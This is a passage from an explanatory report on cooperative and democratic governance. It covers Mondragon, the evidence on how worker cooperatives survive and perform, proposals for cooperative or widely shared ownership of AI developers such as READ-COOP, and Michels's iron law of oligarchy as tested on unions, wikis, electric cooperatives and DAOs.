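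Each cooperative is a separate legal body with its own members. IRES's *Mondragon Cooperatives Governance Model* (2025) describes most of the bodies that share control within it:

- The general assembly of all the members meets at least once a year, votes on major questions and elects the governing council.
- The governing council is the board of directors. It usually appoints the manager, although IRES attributes that appointment to the assembly.
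- The manager and senior staff run the business day to day.
- The social council advises the governing council and carries information between members and the governing bodies.
- The audit committee, which the assembly elects, checks that management follows the cooperative's rules.

The social council exists because members are both owners and workers. As owners, they might accept a pay cut to fund a new production line, but as workers they would have to live on less. The governing council has to keep the business solvent and may give too little weight to members' lost income, so the social council argues on their behalf as workers. It can only advise, so members who want to overrule the governing council have to do so in the assembly.

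According to Mondragon, more than 650 representatives of its cooperatives meet in a congress each year to set the group's general policy. A standing commission of 16 elected members represents the group's divisions. The group works like a federation, in which power comes from the individual cooperatives. A cooperative's members can vote to leave the group, as those of Orona and Ulma, two of the largest industrial cooperatives, did in 2022.

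New members contribute capital, about €16,000 in recent years, and can usually pay in instalments. The cooperative records each member's capital in an individual account. It adds part of any annual surplus to the account in proportion to the member's work, and can deduct part of any loss. Members can normally withdraw the balance only when they leave or retire. If a member contributes €16,000 and the cooperative adds an average of €2,000 a year, the account will hold €56,000 after 20 years, excluding any interest. The member will still have one vote, the same as a new member.

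Mondragon's cooperatives also limit pay differences. At first the highest-paid member could earn no more than three times as much as the lowest-paid, and the limit is now typically about six times. A manager who gained influence would therefore earn little extra money from it, but the limit makes it harder to recruit executives who could earn far more elsewhere.

The cooperatives support one another by pooling part of their profits and losses and by paying into common funds for education, new businesses and members in difficulty. Workers can also move from a cooperative with too few orders to one that needs staff. These arrangements reduce the risk workers face from having both their jobs and their savings in the same business, but they could not save Fagor, the group's household-appliance maker, in 2013.

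*Innovations in Corporate Governance*, an older case study, treats Mondragon's performance as evidence that a well-designed governance structure gives a business a lasting advantage. One successful group is weak evidence, since Mondragon also had an unusual founder, a close-knit region and its own bank. If the structure generally gave businesses such an advantage, cooperatives should also be common in other places and industries.

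### Members with different interests

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann has the most influential explanation of why they are not. *Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) defines a firm's owners as the people with the right to control it and take its net earnings. They could be any group that deals with the firm, including lenders, workers, customers and suppliers. Each group faces costs if it does not own the firm. Workers with skills that no other employer needs, for instance, are open to exploitation. But ownership has costs too, because owners have to bear risk, supervise managers and agree on decisions. Hansmann expects ownership to go to whichever group makes the total of these costs lowest.

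He thinks worker-owned firms are bad at reaching agreement. Investors in a company mostly want it to make money, but workers may disagree about how hard to work, how much to invest, how to set wages and whose jobs to protect. For example, a cooperative might have 60 members at an old factory and 40 at a new one. If closing the old factory would raise total earnings but cost its workers their jobs, they would have enough votes to block the closure. They could accept compensation from the other 40, but the two groups would have to negotiate the amount and trust that the deal would last.

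Hansmann's theory implies that worker ownership should be most common where members do similar work. Pencavel (2020) finds it in law, medicine, accounting and investment banking, as well as taxi driving, refuse collection and trucking. These trades have little in common except that many of the owners in each do much the same job. But several also need little capital, so the pattern does not prove that similar work is the main cause.

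French cooperatives are harder for him to explain. Fakhfakh and colleagues note that most of them employ people with fairly varied jobs and pay. Mondragon also employs people in very different trades, but it divides them among separate cooperatives, so engineers and shop workers rarely have to settle their differences in one assembly.

Pay is an obvious source of conflict. If most members earn less than the average, they can vote to narrow the gap, and the most productive may then leave for better-paid jobs. In Benveniste's study of Italian worker buyouts, where employees bought a failing employer's assets and formed a cooperative, pay did become more equal. Relative to similar firms that stayed in conventional ownership, wages fell by 12.7% near the top of the pay scale, 5.5% in the middle and 3.5% near the bottom. The gap also narrowed among people who stayed throughout, so the change was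 not simply due to high earners leaving. These figures exclude labour dividends, which may have made up for the average loss.

### The horizon problem

A member who plans to leave in a few years has little reason to vote for an investment that will pay off over decades. Economists call this the horizon problem. Suppose that a cooperative can distribute a euro to a member or put it into collective reserves to buy equipment. The equipment will raise that member's income by a rate *r* every year until they leave after *T* years, but they will never get the euro back. If they took the euro now, they could save it at an interest rate *i* and keep both the interest and the euro. They do equally well from the two choices when

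*r* = *i* / (1 − (1 + *i*)^−*T*).

With an interest rate of 5%, the equipment would have to earn the following returns to win the member's vote.

| Years until the member leaves | Return needed each year (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23.1 |
| 10 | 13.0 |
| 20 | 8.0 |
| 40 | 5.8 |
| Shareholder who can sell at full value | 5.0 |

Equipment that earned 10% a year would be a good investment by ordinary standards, but members who expected to leave within 14 years would be better off voting against it. If they were a majority, the cooperative would not buy it.

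Individual accounts like Mondragon's solve part of this problem. If the cooperative credits the euro to the member's account and repays it when they leave, the member needs a return of only 5%, however long they stay. But a member who leaves in year five still gains nothing from a product that first makes money in year eight, whereas a shareholder could sell their shares to someone willing to pay for those future profits.

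Cooperatives could let departing members sell their places for the same reason, but few do. *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?* (Burdín, 2013) explains that the buyer of a place in a worker cooperative has to do the job as well as pay for it, unlike the buyer of a share in an ordinary company. A departing member might sell to the highest bidder and leave colleagues with an incompetent replacement. Where such markets have existed, places seem to have sold for less than they were worth.

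The French solution is to require cooperatives by law to reinvest a share of every profit, which leaves members only part of the decision. Fakhfakh and colleagues found that French cooperatives' fixed assets grew at least as fast as those of conventional firms in every industry they studied. This shows that worker-controlled firms can invest steadily, but not that members would choose to invest as much without the legal requirement. In Uruguay, where most worker cooperatives also own their assets collectively, survey data from 2009 showed that cooperatives invested at lower rates than conventional firms.

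### Evidence on survival

Burdín found that about 40% of Uruguayan worker cooperatives that started between February 1997 and July 2009 closed during that period, compared with 53% of conventional firms. If disagreement and short horizons were as damaging as the theories suggest, the cooperatives should have closed more often. The figures come from social security records on 29,125 firms, including 223 cooperatives that started with no more than one hired employee for every five members.

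The raw figures are not a fair comparison, because cooperatives legally need at least six workers, while most of the conventional firms had fewer, and very small firms close more often. Burdín therefore excluded firms with fewer than six workers and adjusted for starting size and wages, industry, founding year and differences in payroll tax. After these adjustments, an open cooperative was 29% less likely to close at any given time than a comparable conventional firm. If 10% of conventional firms closed in a year, about 7% of comparable cooperatives would.

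Cooperatives' survival advantage came from services. In a version of the analysis that included the smallest firms and did not adjust for tax, service cooperatives had a 46% lower risk of closing, while the differences in manufacturing and transport were not statistically significant. This fits the idea that cooperatives do best where they need less capital.

The cooperatives' survival advantage was slightly larger in the growth years of 2004 to 2007 than in the severe crisis of 1999 to 2002, when jobs were scarcest. This suggests that members were not simply keeping weak businesses open because they had nowhere else to work. Steadier employment accounted for about a third of the advantage. Cooperatives tended to adjust pay instead of dismissing people when business was bad, which may have preserved skills and encouraged members to share labour-saving ideas without fear of losing their jobs.

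Survival is also an incomplete measure of success, because a cooperative could outlast its competitors while paying its members less and producing less per hour. The social security records contained no direct measure of output. In the 2009 survey, Uruguayan cooperatives had lower value added per worker (the value of output minus bought-in goods and services), although they also had less capital per worker.

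### Evidence on productivity

The French study measures output directly. Fakhfakh and colleagues used two data sets covering some 7,000 firms a year, about 500 of them worker cooperatives, between 1987 and 1996. Firms in the main comparison had at least 20 employees. For each industry, the researchers estimated how much value added a firm would produce with a given amount of capital and labour, allowing for its share of managers and some other workforce differences. They then tested whether cooperatives produced more or less than this.

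In most industries there was no significant difference. Cooperatives did better in paper and wood, by 18.3% in the most careful estimate. The same method also showed a 7.4% advantage for them in printing and publishing, but a simpler method did not.

The researchers also estimated how much each kind of firm would produce if it kept its own capital and staff but organised production like the other. In several industries, conventional firms would have produced more by working as cooperatives did. Cooperatives would have gained nothing by switching, with one exception that the more careful method reversed. These are statistical projections, and no firm made the change. The cooperatives' methods might work well because of the people who choose to work there, and could fail with a different workforce.

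Self-selection affects both the French and the Uruguayan results. People who join a cooperative may be unusually motivated, and founders may pick an industry that suits a cooperative. Burdín cites laboratory experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to democratic or conventional groups. Democratic control seemed to increase effort, but a short experiment cannot reproduce years of shared ownership.

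Benveniste reduces the problem by following the same firms before and after a change of ownership. He matched 93 Italian buyouts with 326 firms that restructured in the same year but stayed in conventional ownership. Basic weekly pay fell by about 9% at the buyouts, but total pay may have risen slightly if they paid the largest labour dividends the law allowed. Value added per worker was 14% higher and assets per worker 21% lower, but neither result was statistically significant, and only 34 of the buyouts had the financial accounts needed to calculate them. There is therefore no sign that efficiency fell, but the data are too limited to rule out a moderate loss or underinvestment. Employment also fell by 36% in the first year, probably because many workers did not want to risk their savings, and then recovered. The workers who stayed may therefore have been the most committed.

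*What do we know about worker co-operatives?*, an international review by Virginie Pérotin, concludes that worker cooperatives are more productive than conventional businesses. The French study, which she co-wrote, supports the weaker claim that they are usually about as productive and sometimes more so.

### Why there are so few

France had about 1,900 worker cooperatives in 2008, fewer than 0.2% of firms with employees. Kremer (1997) calls their scarcity puzzling, because a cooperative can legally avoid much of its corporate income tax by paying out profits as wages. Burdín concludes that high failure rates are unlikely to explain the scarcity in Uruguay, and suggests looking at what stops people from starting cooperatives and existing ones from growing.

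The rules that prevent a cooperative's founders from keeping control also remove much of the financial reward for founding it, which gives founders a reason to choose another form. Someone who builds a company worth €10 million and keeps 40% of it can sell that stake for €4 million. If the same person had founded a French worker cooperative, they would leave with roughly what they had paid for their shares, and every new colleague would have reduced their share of the vote.

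Raising money is difficult too. Most workers have little to invest, and those with savings take a large risk by putting them into the business that also pays their wages. Lenders may worry that members will vote themselves high pay and leave too little to repay the loan. Outside investors could ask for board seats, but a cooperative that gave them a majority would no longer be under its members' control. A small law practice can avoid this trade-off between investment and control because it needs little more than an office and its members' skills, but the leading AI developers cannot because they have to spend billions on equipment.

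## Cooperative and widely shared ownership of AI

Cooperatives that develop their own AI are rare and work on a far smaller scale than OpenAI or Anthropic. The best-documented is READ-COOP in Innsbruck, Austria, which runs Transkribus, a service that turns images of old handwriting into searchable text. More ambitious plans to share ownership of AI are still proposals, and some would give people income or a chance to buy shares but little control.

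### READ-COOP's members and votes

Researchers at several European universities built Transkribus with €10.6 million in EU grants. When the grants ended in June 2019, they needed another way to pay for it. Günter Mühlberger, who led the work in Innsbruck, had suggested a cooperative in a 2015 grant application, and the cooperative, READ-COOP, started on 1 July 2019 with 12 founding signatories. Terras, Anzinger and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account in *The artificial intelligence cooperative*. Most of them have served on READ-COOP's board, so they had reason to present the cooperative favourably.

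READ-COOP had 271 members in 37 countries in February 2026, and Transkribus had more than 500,000 registered users, according to InovaCoop, a Brazilian website about innovation in cooperatives. That is about one member for every 1,800 users. Anyone can use the service, but only those who buy shares can vote.

| | Individuals | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first vote | €250 (one share) | €1,000 (four shares) |
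| Most votes a member can have | 1 | 5 |
| Cost of the most votes | €250 | €5,000 (20 shares) |
| Annual fee | €62.50 | €250 |

A large library can have five times as many votes as a historian, so this is not strictly one vote per member. But the cap prevents a rich member from buying control, because an institution that spent €1 million on shares would still have five votes.

In October 2024, individuals made up 45% of the 227 members and owned 10% of the shares. If each individual had bought one share, individuals would have had roughly 30% of the votes, and all the members together would have put in about €250,000. The public grants that funded the technology's development were about 40 times that amount.

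Members vote on finances and changes to the statutes at a general meeting. The board has two to five directors, including at least two employees, who all serve terms of up to three years. Mühlberger's term as chair and the managing director's term both ended in May 2025, so the founding leadership has already handed over without a crisis. Attendance at the annual meeting fell from 62% of 55 members in 2020 to 29% of 255 members in 2025. Members present at the 2025 meeting, in person or by proxy, held 41% of the votes.

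The cooperative earns its money from customers. Users get some free credits each month and pay to process more pages, and archives pay for large transcription projects. Membership fees would have brought in only about €38,000 in 2024. READ-COOP then had 36 staff, equivalent to about 21 full-time jobs, and had recently cut staff costs from 85% to 70% of turnover. If each full-time job cost €60,000 a year, turnover would have been about €1.8 million. READ-COOP's *A cooperative to unlock our written past* states that it reinvests all profits and distributes none to shareholders.

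Only seven of READ-COOP's employees were members in October 2024, so it is mainly a cooperative of customers, although employees have seats on the board.

### Who trains the models

Users do much of the training. An archive uploads scanned pages, types out or corrects the text of some of them, and uses the matched images and text to train a model that can read the rest. According to Edinburgh Innovations, archives, scholars and the public supply the training data, and computer scientists develop the technology. READ-COOP also combines data from many users to train larger models. Members including Amsterdam's city archive and the Dutch national archive supplied data for one called Dutch Demeter, which was trained on 18 million words and gets about 5% of characters wrong.

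Users can export their transcripts but not the models, which run only on READ-COOP's systems. Thibault Clérice, a researcher at the French institute Inria, criticised this in his review of the first version of Terras and colleagues' article. He asked how READ-COOP differed from OpenAI, since both used customers' data to improve models that they sold and did not publish. Terras and colleagues reply that large AI companies could copy anything READ-COOP published, and that members have a say in how it uses the technology. Having a say matters more because a dissatisfied archive cannot take its model elsewhere, but the hundreds of thousands of users who have not joined have no say.

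Clérice also doubted that the cooperative form explained Transkribus's success. Transkribus was the first service of its kind, and each archive that joined made it more useful to the others. In a 2023 survey, seven of 34 members mentioned the discount on processing as a reason for joining, and only three mentioned influence over the cooperative's direction. The survey probably overstates members' commitment, because the respondents were mostly early members and unusually active. One of them thought the meetings sometimes resembled marketing events.

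Large language models now compete with Transkribus at reading handwriting. In *Bringing AI back to the community* (Park, 2026), READ-COOP's two executive directors said they planned to connect existing language models to the service instead of building their own from scratch. Users will have to opt in, and READ-COOP will tell them what data the company providing the model receives. Members can vote on whether to offer such a connection, but they do not control the company's model, its price or whether it remains available.

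### Cooperatives for data and computing

Terras and colleagues spent a year looking for another cooperative that developed and hosted its own AI for others to use, but had found none by October 2024. Worker cooperatives such as Animorph and Code-Operative offer clients machine learning expertise rather than running an AI platform.

Data cooperatives are more common. They pool their members' data and let the members decide together who may use it. MIDATA, which Swiss researchers founded in 2015, helps people control how their health data is used. PescaData works with small-scale fishing organisations in Latin America and the Caribbean. EU law has explicitly recognised the services of data cooperatives since September 2023.

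A data cooperative can refuse to supply an AI developer or set conditions, but its bargaining power depends on how scarce the data are. A developer can ignore a cooperative with 100,000 patient records if it can get ten million similar ones from hospitals, but it may have to accept the terms of a cooperative that holds most of the records for a rare disease. A cooperative also loses some bargaining power once it hands over the data, because the developer can keep using a model trained on them after the contract ends.

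*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) classifies arrangements like these by the resource that people share, in five layers: data, computing power ("compute"), models, knowledge and evaluation (such as the tests that compare models), and energy. It has no separate layer for applications such as the Transkribus service. The table applies these layers to READ-COOP and MIDATA, and to projects that the paper discusses: BigScience, a research collaboration that released an open language model, and public computing programmes in the United States (the National AI Research Resource) and Europe (EuroHPC).

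| Example | Shared layers | Who makes the main decisions |
|---|---|---|
| READ-COOP | Data, models and some compute | Members and the board |
| MIDATA | Data | People who supply the data |
| BigScience | Models | Participating researchers |
| National AI Research Resource, EuroHPC | Compute | Public bodies |

Compute is the hardest of these to share. Thousands of people can copy a dataset without using it up, but while one person is using all of a chip's capacity, nobody else can use that chip. A group that shares chips therefore needs rules about who goes first and who pays.

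Garrido-Merchán also compares how groups govern shared resources, using eight principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom drew from long-lasting fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. One is that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. He considers this the clearest difference between a commons and a company, where owners make the rules. Public computing programmes give researchers access but not necessarily a vote. READ-COOP comes closer to this principle because any user can join, but joining costs €250 plus an annual fee, which is a lot for an occasional user.

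### Shared Code and gradual conversion

Most proposals for large AI companies would add voters or vetoes to the existing structure. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, written with Nathan Schneider, a scholar of cooperative ownership, offers companies several options.

| Option | Who would gain power | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Worker committees | Employees | Influence decisions that managers now make |
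| Special employee shares | Employees | Elect directors with extra votes |
| Stakeholder council | Rotating experts and members of the public | Advise or decide on contentious questions, perhaps with a board seat |
| Golden share | An outside body with stated values | Block specific breaches of the mission |
| Purpose trust | Trustees | Own the company for its stated purpose |
| Cooperative infrastructure | Organisations that use it | Run a shared service together |

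These options give very different amounts of power. A council with one of seven board seats has a seventh of the power, by the Banzhaf index, if the directors vote independently. If four other directors always vote together, it has none. A golden share gives its holder a veto without a board seat, but only over the breaches its terms describe. A council that can only advise has no formal power, and a company that chooses which questions to send it can withhold the difficult ones.

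When the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks went public in 2021, for example, it gave its employees special shares with ten votes each. Such shares spread control if thousands of employees own them, but not if the founders, who are usually employees too, own most of them. The Collective Intelligence Project acknowledges that highly paid AI staff may put their own wealth before the public interest, so it also recommends public participation.

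Fully converting a company to democratic ownership would require its shareholders to sell or give away control. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion when it listed, so half of the company would cost about $750 billion at that price. The price would probably rise once shareholders knew that a buyer needed their shares.

A company could instead convert gradually by giving new shares to a trust whose members elect the trustees. If the new shares made up 2% of the enlarged total each year, and the company issued no others, the trust would own 9.6% after five years and just over half after 35 years. If each of the trust's shares had ten votes and every other share had one, the trust would have 51.5% of the votes after five years. This would dilute existing shareholders, so it would be easiest to agree on before outside investors arrive. It would not work at Anthropic without the founders'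 consent, because their special share always has 50.1% of the general vote.

Nonprofit ownership, unlike cooperative ownership, can remove shareholders' control without giving workers, users or the public any votes, as OpenAI's self-appointing board showed in 2023.

### Open Global Investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes spreading ownership through the stock market. One or more companies developing AGI would sell shares to people, investment funds and governments around the world. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom hopes foreign governments with a stake in the profits would have less reason to race against the companies or sabotage them. He also thinks powerful investors would defend the companies' property rights.

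Within each class of shares, votes would be proportional to capital. Bostrom's illustration has three classes, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Everyone could buy the first class. The other two might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI, and founders and other key parties might get the third. If the third class made up 1% of all shares and the first class made up the rest, holders of the third class would have 91% of the votes and could outvote the public even if the public owned the other 99% of shares.

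To answer the charge that the model would favour the rich, Bostrom compares it with nationalisation by the United States. He uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide ownership of shares. For a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else, it would be about 0.96, because 95.8% of the world's people would have no stake.

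The comparison comes out differently when measured by how few people could form a majority. In Bostrom's idealised national project, a majority would be half of all Americans, or 2.1% of the world's population. By his figures, the richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth and probably a larger share of its stocks, so they might have a majority in his global company even if every share had one vote. Neither calculation covers day-to-day control. Officials would run the national project, and Bostrom notes that three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies.

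He accepts that poor countries would have very little influence per person, but argues that realistic alternatives would give them even less. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who cannot afford them and let those people decide how to vote. This part of the proposal is closest to a cooperative, but it would depend entirely on each organisation's rules.

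As Bostrom says, existing companies already partly resemble his model. SpaceX and Anthropic moved closer to it when they listed in 2026 and let the public buy shares, but each company's founders kept a majority of the votes.

### Income without votes

A public fund can own part of an AI company and pay people an income without giving them any control. Anthropic has reportedly contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. If so, the stake would have been worth about $75 billion when the company listed, or roughly $9 for each person in the world.

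The fund would normally have no vote if it held Class N shares. Class A shares would give it about 2.5% of the general vote, too little to outvote the founders, and no say over the directors elected by Anthropic's trust. People who received money from the fund would have even less control unless they could choose its managers or instruct them how to vote.

A public fund that owns shares in AI companies is useful even if the shares carry no votes. If AI moves a large part of the world's earnings from workers to the owners of a few companies, the fund could return some of that money to the public. Taxes can do the same without the government owning any shares. But neither would let the public stop the release of a dangerous model, and people who relied on payments from the fund might oppose delaying a release if the delay reduced their payments.

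### How much money members would need

The strongest practical argument against cooperative AI is its cost. Anthropic itself raised $81.3 billion from its listing. The headline total was higher, at $107.3 billion, partly because its founders also sold shares. Its reported commitments to buy and lease computing power and other resources totalled about $895 billion. The table divides these amounts equally among the members of hypothetical cooperatives.

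| Members | Each member's share of $81.3 billion | Each member's share of $895 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 workers | $16.3 million | $179 million |
| 650,000 users | $125,000 | $1.4 million |
| 1 million users | $81,300 | $895,000 |
| 12 million users | $6,775 | $74,600 |
| 1.2 billion users | $68 | $746 |

A worker cooperative could not raise this money from its members. A new member at Mondragon contributes about €16,000. To cover the first amount alone, each of the 5,000 workers would need to contribute roughly a thousand times that.

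A user cooperative looks affordable only if nearly all 1.2 billion users join. If 1% joined, each member would have to pay $6,775. At READ-COOP's ratio of members to users, about 650,000 people would join, and each would have to pay $125,000. Many people would also prefer to use the service without buying a share, since one more member would hardly affect whether the service survived.

A cooperative would need less capital at the start than the $895 billion, because a company pays such commitments over several years and can use money from its customers. But suppliers will sign contracts of that size only with buyers they expect can pay, so a new cooperative would need large reserves or a guarantor.

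### Raising money without giving up control

Members would be most clearly in control if they bought compute together and owned smaller models. Non-voting shares and public funding could pay for larger projects, but members would keep control in practice only if they could manage without further money from those funders.

Non-voting shares let a cooperative raise money from investors while its members keep all the votes. READ-COOP does something similar on a small scale by letting members buy more shares after they reach the voting limit. Anthropic's listing is evidence that investors will pay enormous sums for very little control. Buyers of its Class A shares had no prospect of outvoting the founders, but they could expect to share fully in any growth in profits. Many cooperatives limit the return on capital, as Italian worker cooperatives must, which gives investors less reason to accept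 the risk. A cooperative that removed the limit might raise more, but most of its profits could then go to outsiders. Investors could also refuse to provide more money unless members gave them vetoes or changed a decision.

Public funding avoids the need for a financial return. It paid for the technology behind READ-COOP, and the members later took over a working service with thousands of users. Terras and colleagues want research funders to encourage more projects to become cooperatives in this way, but they acknowledge that READ-COOP is unusual and that few cooperatives could get such large grants. A leading AI developer would need thousands of times as much, probably every year. A government that paid this much would want conditions, and even without a vote it could influence decisions by threatening to withdraw its money.

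Organisations can also buy compute together. In 2012 and 2013, before READ-COOP existed, Mühlberger discussed a cooperative through which universities could buy text recognition at wholesale prices. A thousand universities and public bodies that each paid $1 million a year could buy $1 billion of computing power a year. That would be very useful for research, but it is only about 1/81 of what Anthropic raised in one listing. Members could cap each organisation's votes, as READ-COOP does, so that the largest buyers did not take over. They could also use federated learning, which trains one model on data that stay with each organisation. They would still depend on chipmakers, and on cloud providers if they rented computers.

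Smaller models cost far less, and READ-COOP has shown that members can own and improve them for a specific task. A cooperative of hospitals could own a model that drafts clinical notes, and a cooperative of local newspapers could own one that searches their archives. Members could decide what data to use, when to release a new version and how much to charge. These cooperatives would not control the developers of the most powerful general models, and a cooperative that came to rely on one of those models would lose some control over its own service.

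## Whether members keep control as an organisation grows

The share of READ-COOP's members who attend its annual meeting fell by more than half as the cooperative grew. In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels argued that something like this happens to every large democratic organisation, leaving a small group of leaders in control even when members have equal votes. Researchers have since tested his claim on a printers' union, wikis, electricity suppliers and Mondragon, the Basque group of worker cooperatives, with mixed results.

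### How equal votes produce unequal power

Michels studied European socialist parties and trade unions, particularly Germany's Social Democratic Party. He chose organisations that believed in equality because, if even they developed a ruling group, others could hardly avoid one. In *Political Parties*, he blamed the practical needs of running a large organisation more than the character of its leaders. His argument runs roughly as follows:

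1. A large membership has to delegate. If everyone in a ten-member cooperative speaks for five minutes, a discussion takes 50 minutes. With 1,000 members it would take more than 83 hours.
2. The people who do the delegated work learn to read the accounts, negotiate and run meetings. The other members go back to their jobs and learn none of this.
3. The leaders then decide which proposals reach a meeting and what members read about them beforehand.
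4. Members stop attending, because one vote in thousands rarely changes a result and the questions have become hard to follow.
5. When a post falls vacant, the leaders recommend someone they know, and members have heard of few other candidates.
6. Leaders come to depend on their posts for income and status. They avoid risks to the organisation even when its original aims call for them.

Low attendance gives extra power to any group that always turns up. Suppose a cooperative has 10,000 members, and 300 of them, mostly staff and friends of the directors, always vote for the board's candidates. The table shows how much of the remaining vote a challenger needs to win.

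| Turnout (%) | Votes cast | Votes outside the loyal 300 | Share of those votes a challenger needs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 4,700 | 53.2 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,700 | 58.9 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 700 | 71.6 |
| 5 | 500 | 200 | Cannot win |

The loyal group is only 3% of the membership, yet at 5% turnout the board cannot lose.

Michels called this tendency the "iron law of oligarchy" (rule by a few). A single large organisation that stayed democratic would disprove it as a law, but testing it as a tendency requires comparing many organisations.

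### The typographers' union

The best-known exception is the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in the United States and Canada. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied it in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two permanent parties competed for the union's offices, and members repeatedly voted out sitting leaders. In most other American unions of the time, national leaders rarely faced a serious challenger.

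Lipset and his colleagues thought several conditions kept the union democratic. The losing party survived each election, so members always had other experienced leaders to choose from and a second account of what the officers were doing. Local branches had existed before the national union and kept much of their independence, which gave the opposition places to organise. Printers often worked nights and spent their free time together in clubs and sports teams, where they could learn about union politics without relying on the leadership.

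Printers also earned good wages, so an officer who lost an election could return to the trade without losing much income or standing, and had less reason to cling to office. Most members did similar work and wanted similar things from employers, which made it easier for each side to accept defeat. Hansmann also cites shared interests to explain why worker ownership succeeds among people with similar jobs.

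The union disproves the strict version of Michels's law, but it gives limited guidance to anyone designing an organisation. Lipset and his colleagues chose it because it was unusual, and its favourable conditions all occurred together, so one case cannot show which were necessary. Its party system grew out of conflicts over secret societies among nineteenth-century printers, and a founder cannot recreate that history through a charter. The researchers were pessimistic about how many other unions could follow its example.

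### Administrators on 683 wikis

A wiki is a website that its readers can edit. Its administrators have extra powers, such as blocking users and deleting pages. Many writers expected wikis to be more democratic than older organisations because anyone can join and contribute. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, Shaw and Hill (2014) tested this by tracking how 683 of the largest wikis hosted by the company Wikia changed as more people contributed to them. They used a record of every edit from 2004 to April 2010.

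They tested both halves of Michels's argument: that a small group takes over the positions of authority, and that its interests then part from those of other members. They found that:

- Larger wikis were less likely to appoint new administrators. When the number of registered contributors rose by one unit on a logarithmic scale, the odds of adding an administrator were only 0.81 times as high. If the scale uses natural logarithms, each doubling of contributors cut the odds by about 14%.
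- Administrators did more of the administrative work. A 1% increase in accounts went with a 3% increase in their administrative edits, after allowing for the total amount of such editing.
- Administrators undid more work by experienced contributors. A 1% increase in accounts went with a 5% increase in these reversals, after allowing for how much those contributors edited.

The last two estimates apply only to small changes. If they held for a doubling of accounts, there would be about eight times as many administrative edits and thirty times as many reversals, which is hard to believe. The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size.

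The evidence on members' interests is also indirect. An administrator who undoes an experienced editor's work may be defending a privilege or removing a mistake from a site that now has more readers. Wikis don't guarantee contributors a vote on who the administrators are, so the study shows what happens when an organisation is open to everyone but has few formal rules, and does not test one member, one vote. Shaw and Hill report averages. Some wikis in their sample stayed much more democratic than others, and they leave the reasons to later research.

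### Turnout in American electric cooperatives

About 900 American cooperatives supply electricity, mostly in rural areas, and each customer is a member with one vote in board elections. ILSR's *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* (2016), by a group that campaigns for local ownership, used government data to show that turnout in these elections was below 10% at more than 70% of cooperatives. Turnout was often 20% to 30% at small, remote cooperatives and below 5% at those around large cities. Many suburban customers do not know that they are members. The difference in turnout fits Michels's argument about size, although remoteness may matter as well.

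Low turnout goes along with safe seats for sitting directors. In 2009, Randy Wilson became the first person to run against a sitting director in the 71-year history of Jackson Energy in Kentucky. He lost by 740 votes to 151, with fewer than 2% of members voting. At Connexus Energy in Minnesota, with 130,000 members, three incumbents beat their challengers in 2019 with between 54% and 74% of the vote, according to MPR News' *Connexus Energy board challengers lose election with low voter turnout* (2019).

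Boards also influence who can stand for election. A US Department of Agriculture survey found that 86% of the cooperatives that responded used a nominating committee to find candidates. ILSR reports that existing directors usually choose this committee at electric cooperatives. A member the committee passes over can collect signatures to stand instead, but the number required ranges from 15 at one cooperative to 250 or more at others.

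Proxies, which let one person cast another's vote, give boards still more power. At Rappahannock Electric Cooperative in Virginia, which has more than 170,000 members, the board mails out proxy forms before each annual meeting and enters members who return them in a prize draw. It treats a form that names nobody as a proxy for itself. In 2021, according to the draft book chapter *Grassroots Democracies?*, Roddy Mitchell won 3,613 votes from members, more than twice as many as anyone else, but the board then gave its 6,049 proxies to the candidate in third place, who won the seat. Those proxies came from fewer than 4% of the members.

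Reported turnout can be high even when members have lost control. Citizens' Electric in Missouri regularly reported turnout above 90%. According to ILSR, this was because a board committee could vote on behalf of any member who had once used a proxy and had not returned a ballot in the current election.

Directors may reply that members stay away because they are satisfied. The manager of a Mississippi cooperative whose all-white board had reappointed itself without elections said this, according to Southern Changes' *A Question of Power*. Turnout at Kauai's cooperative in Hawaii gives the idea some support. It has ranged from the low 20s to 43%, and the cooperative's chairman says it rises when electricity is expensive or an issue is contentious. Members who vote only when something goes wrong may still restrain a board, but only if elections are fair. Kauai's seem to be, since members can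 vote online, by phone or by post, and an outside agency counts the votes. At Rappahannock, angry members would also have to outvote the board's proxies.

Easier voting raises turnout without necessarily changing who wins. Delaware Electric Cooperative introduced online voting during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the number of voters rose from 659 in 2019 to 4,266 in 2021. That was only 4.57% of eligible members, and the incumbents kept their seats against eight other candidates, as Cape Gazette's *Incumbents win in Delaware Electric Cooperative election* (2021) reports. At NineStar Connect in Indiana, early and online voting raised turnout to 1,700 votes, triple the previous record and about a tenth of the membership, and four new directors joined the board that year. NineStar also publishes a statement and a video from every candidate on equal terms, and most of its seats are contested.

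### One token, one vote

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online organisations that vote through a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly), have a different problem because most give one vote to each token, and anyone can buy tokens. This voting rule is closer to that of a company with one vote per share, even if a DAO calls its token holders a community.

| | One member, one vote | One token, one vote |
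|---|---|---|
| Source of a vote | Membership | Ownership of a token |
| Votes one person can buy | One | As many as they can afford |
| Fewest people who can form a majority of 1,000 voters | 501 | Possibly one |
| Need to check identity | Yes, or one person could join many times | No |

Researchers often measure how concentrated control is with the Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of voters who together hold more than 50% of the voting power. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) applied this to delegates, who vote on behalf of token holders. In January 2023, three or fewer delegates held a majority in half of the DAOs it examined, and nine or fewer did in all but four. An earlier study, *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022), found that it took eight delegates to reach a majority at Compound, a lending service, and 11 and 18 at two other DAOs.

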